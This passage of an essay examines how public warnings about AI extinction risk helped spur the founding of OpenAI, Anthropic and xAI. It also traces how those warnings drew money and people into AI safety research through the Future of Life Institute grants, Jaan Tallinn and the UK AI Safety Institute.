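Musk came to fear AI through a private conversation, before he warned the public about it. According to Walter Isaacson's biography *Elon Musk* (2023), Hassabis visited him at SpaceX in 2012 and told him that AI might threaten humanity. Musk then invested $5 million in DeepMind, partly to monitor it, and later tried unsuccessfully to stop Google from buying the company. In August 2014 he recommended Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to his followers, and that October he compared developing AI to "summoning the demon".

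In February 2015 Altman recommended the same book on his blog, in a post that called superhuman machine intelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In an email on 25 May, later made public through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he told Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop people from developing AI, and that it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". Altman and Musk announced OpenAI that December.

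This is an almost pure example of the reasoning that critics of publicity fear, and a popular book about the danger contributed to it. The influence of Musk's own speeches is less clear, because he and Altman already knew each other and Musk's quarrel with Google had begun in private conversations.

OpenAI might have found the money without Elon Musk. The company said in 2024 that its nonprofit had received less than $45 million from him and more than $90 million from other donors. It would have had more trouble without the fear of advanced AI, because its mission to develop AI safely for everyone's benefit gave leading researchers a reason to turn down Google's salaries. Without that mission, some of the same people might have built something similar at Google, whose researchers invented the transformer, the design behind modern language models, in 2017. But Google had kept its own chatbot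 from the public before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so OpenAI probably made the commercial race start sooner.

People who worried about advanced AI again founded companies to develop it. Staff who thought OpenAI was not careful enough left and founded Anthropic in 2021. Musk incorporated another AI company, xAI, in March 2023, the same month he signed the letter asking laboratories to pause.

These histories come from a period when few investors believed in general AI, and a persuasive talk or book could have an unusually large effect. By 2026 no one needed a warning to learn that AI was valuable. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, more than 14 times its revenue a year earlier, according to Hashim and colleagues. It also lost $80.7 billion, but the revenue alone does more to draw attention to AI's value than anything Yudkowsky has written. Another speech about extinction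 would probably lead far fewer companies to compete now than in 2010. It might still influence governments, because an official who comes to believe that superintelligence would decide a war may want his own country to have it.

### Money and people for safety research

The publicity also brought in money for safety research. After the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015, Musk's $10 million pledge allowed the Future of Life Institute to invite proposals. Nearly 300 teams applied, and the institute gave 37 of them about $7 million in total. Some of those researchers would have worked on similar problems anyway, but the subject had received almost no grants before.

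Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder, read Yudkowsky's essays in 2009 and went to meet him. He became a major donor to the institute and helped to found research groups on existential risk in Cambridge and, with Tegmark and others, the Future of Life Institute. The influence of public writing is unusually clear in his case. He also invested in DeepMind and Anthropic, so his money went both to research on existential risk and to companies developing advanced AI.

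In Britain, the investor Ian Hogarth published an essay in the Financial Times in April 2023 calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". Two months later the government appointed him to lead a new AI taskforce with £100 million in funding. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November. The government had announced the money before it chose Hogarth, and wanted it partly to strengthen Britain's own AI industry. His appointment helped turn the taskforce towards testing models for danger, and he probably would not have got the post without the essay and the alarm about AI that spring.

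Google reportedly paid about £400 million for DeepMind in 2014, more than fifty times what the institute's 37 safety teams shared in grants the following year. A successful company also attracts further investment, while a research grant runs out. So even if publicity had drawn equal numbers of people into building AI and into safety research, it would still have favoured development.

Some people belonged to both groups. Christiano, whose warning about extinction appeared in the Montana advertisement, worked on safety at OpenAI. In 2017 he and his colleagues published a method for training AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' behaviour. They intended it as a step towards systems that do what people want, and OpenAI later used it to make ChatGPT.
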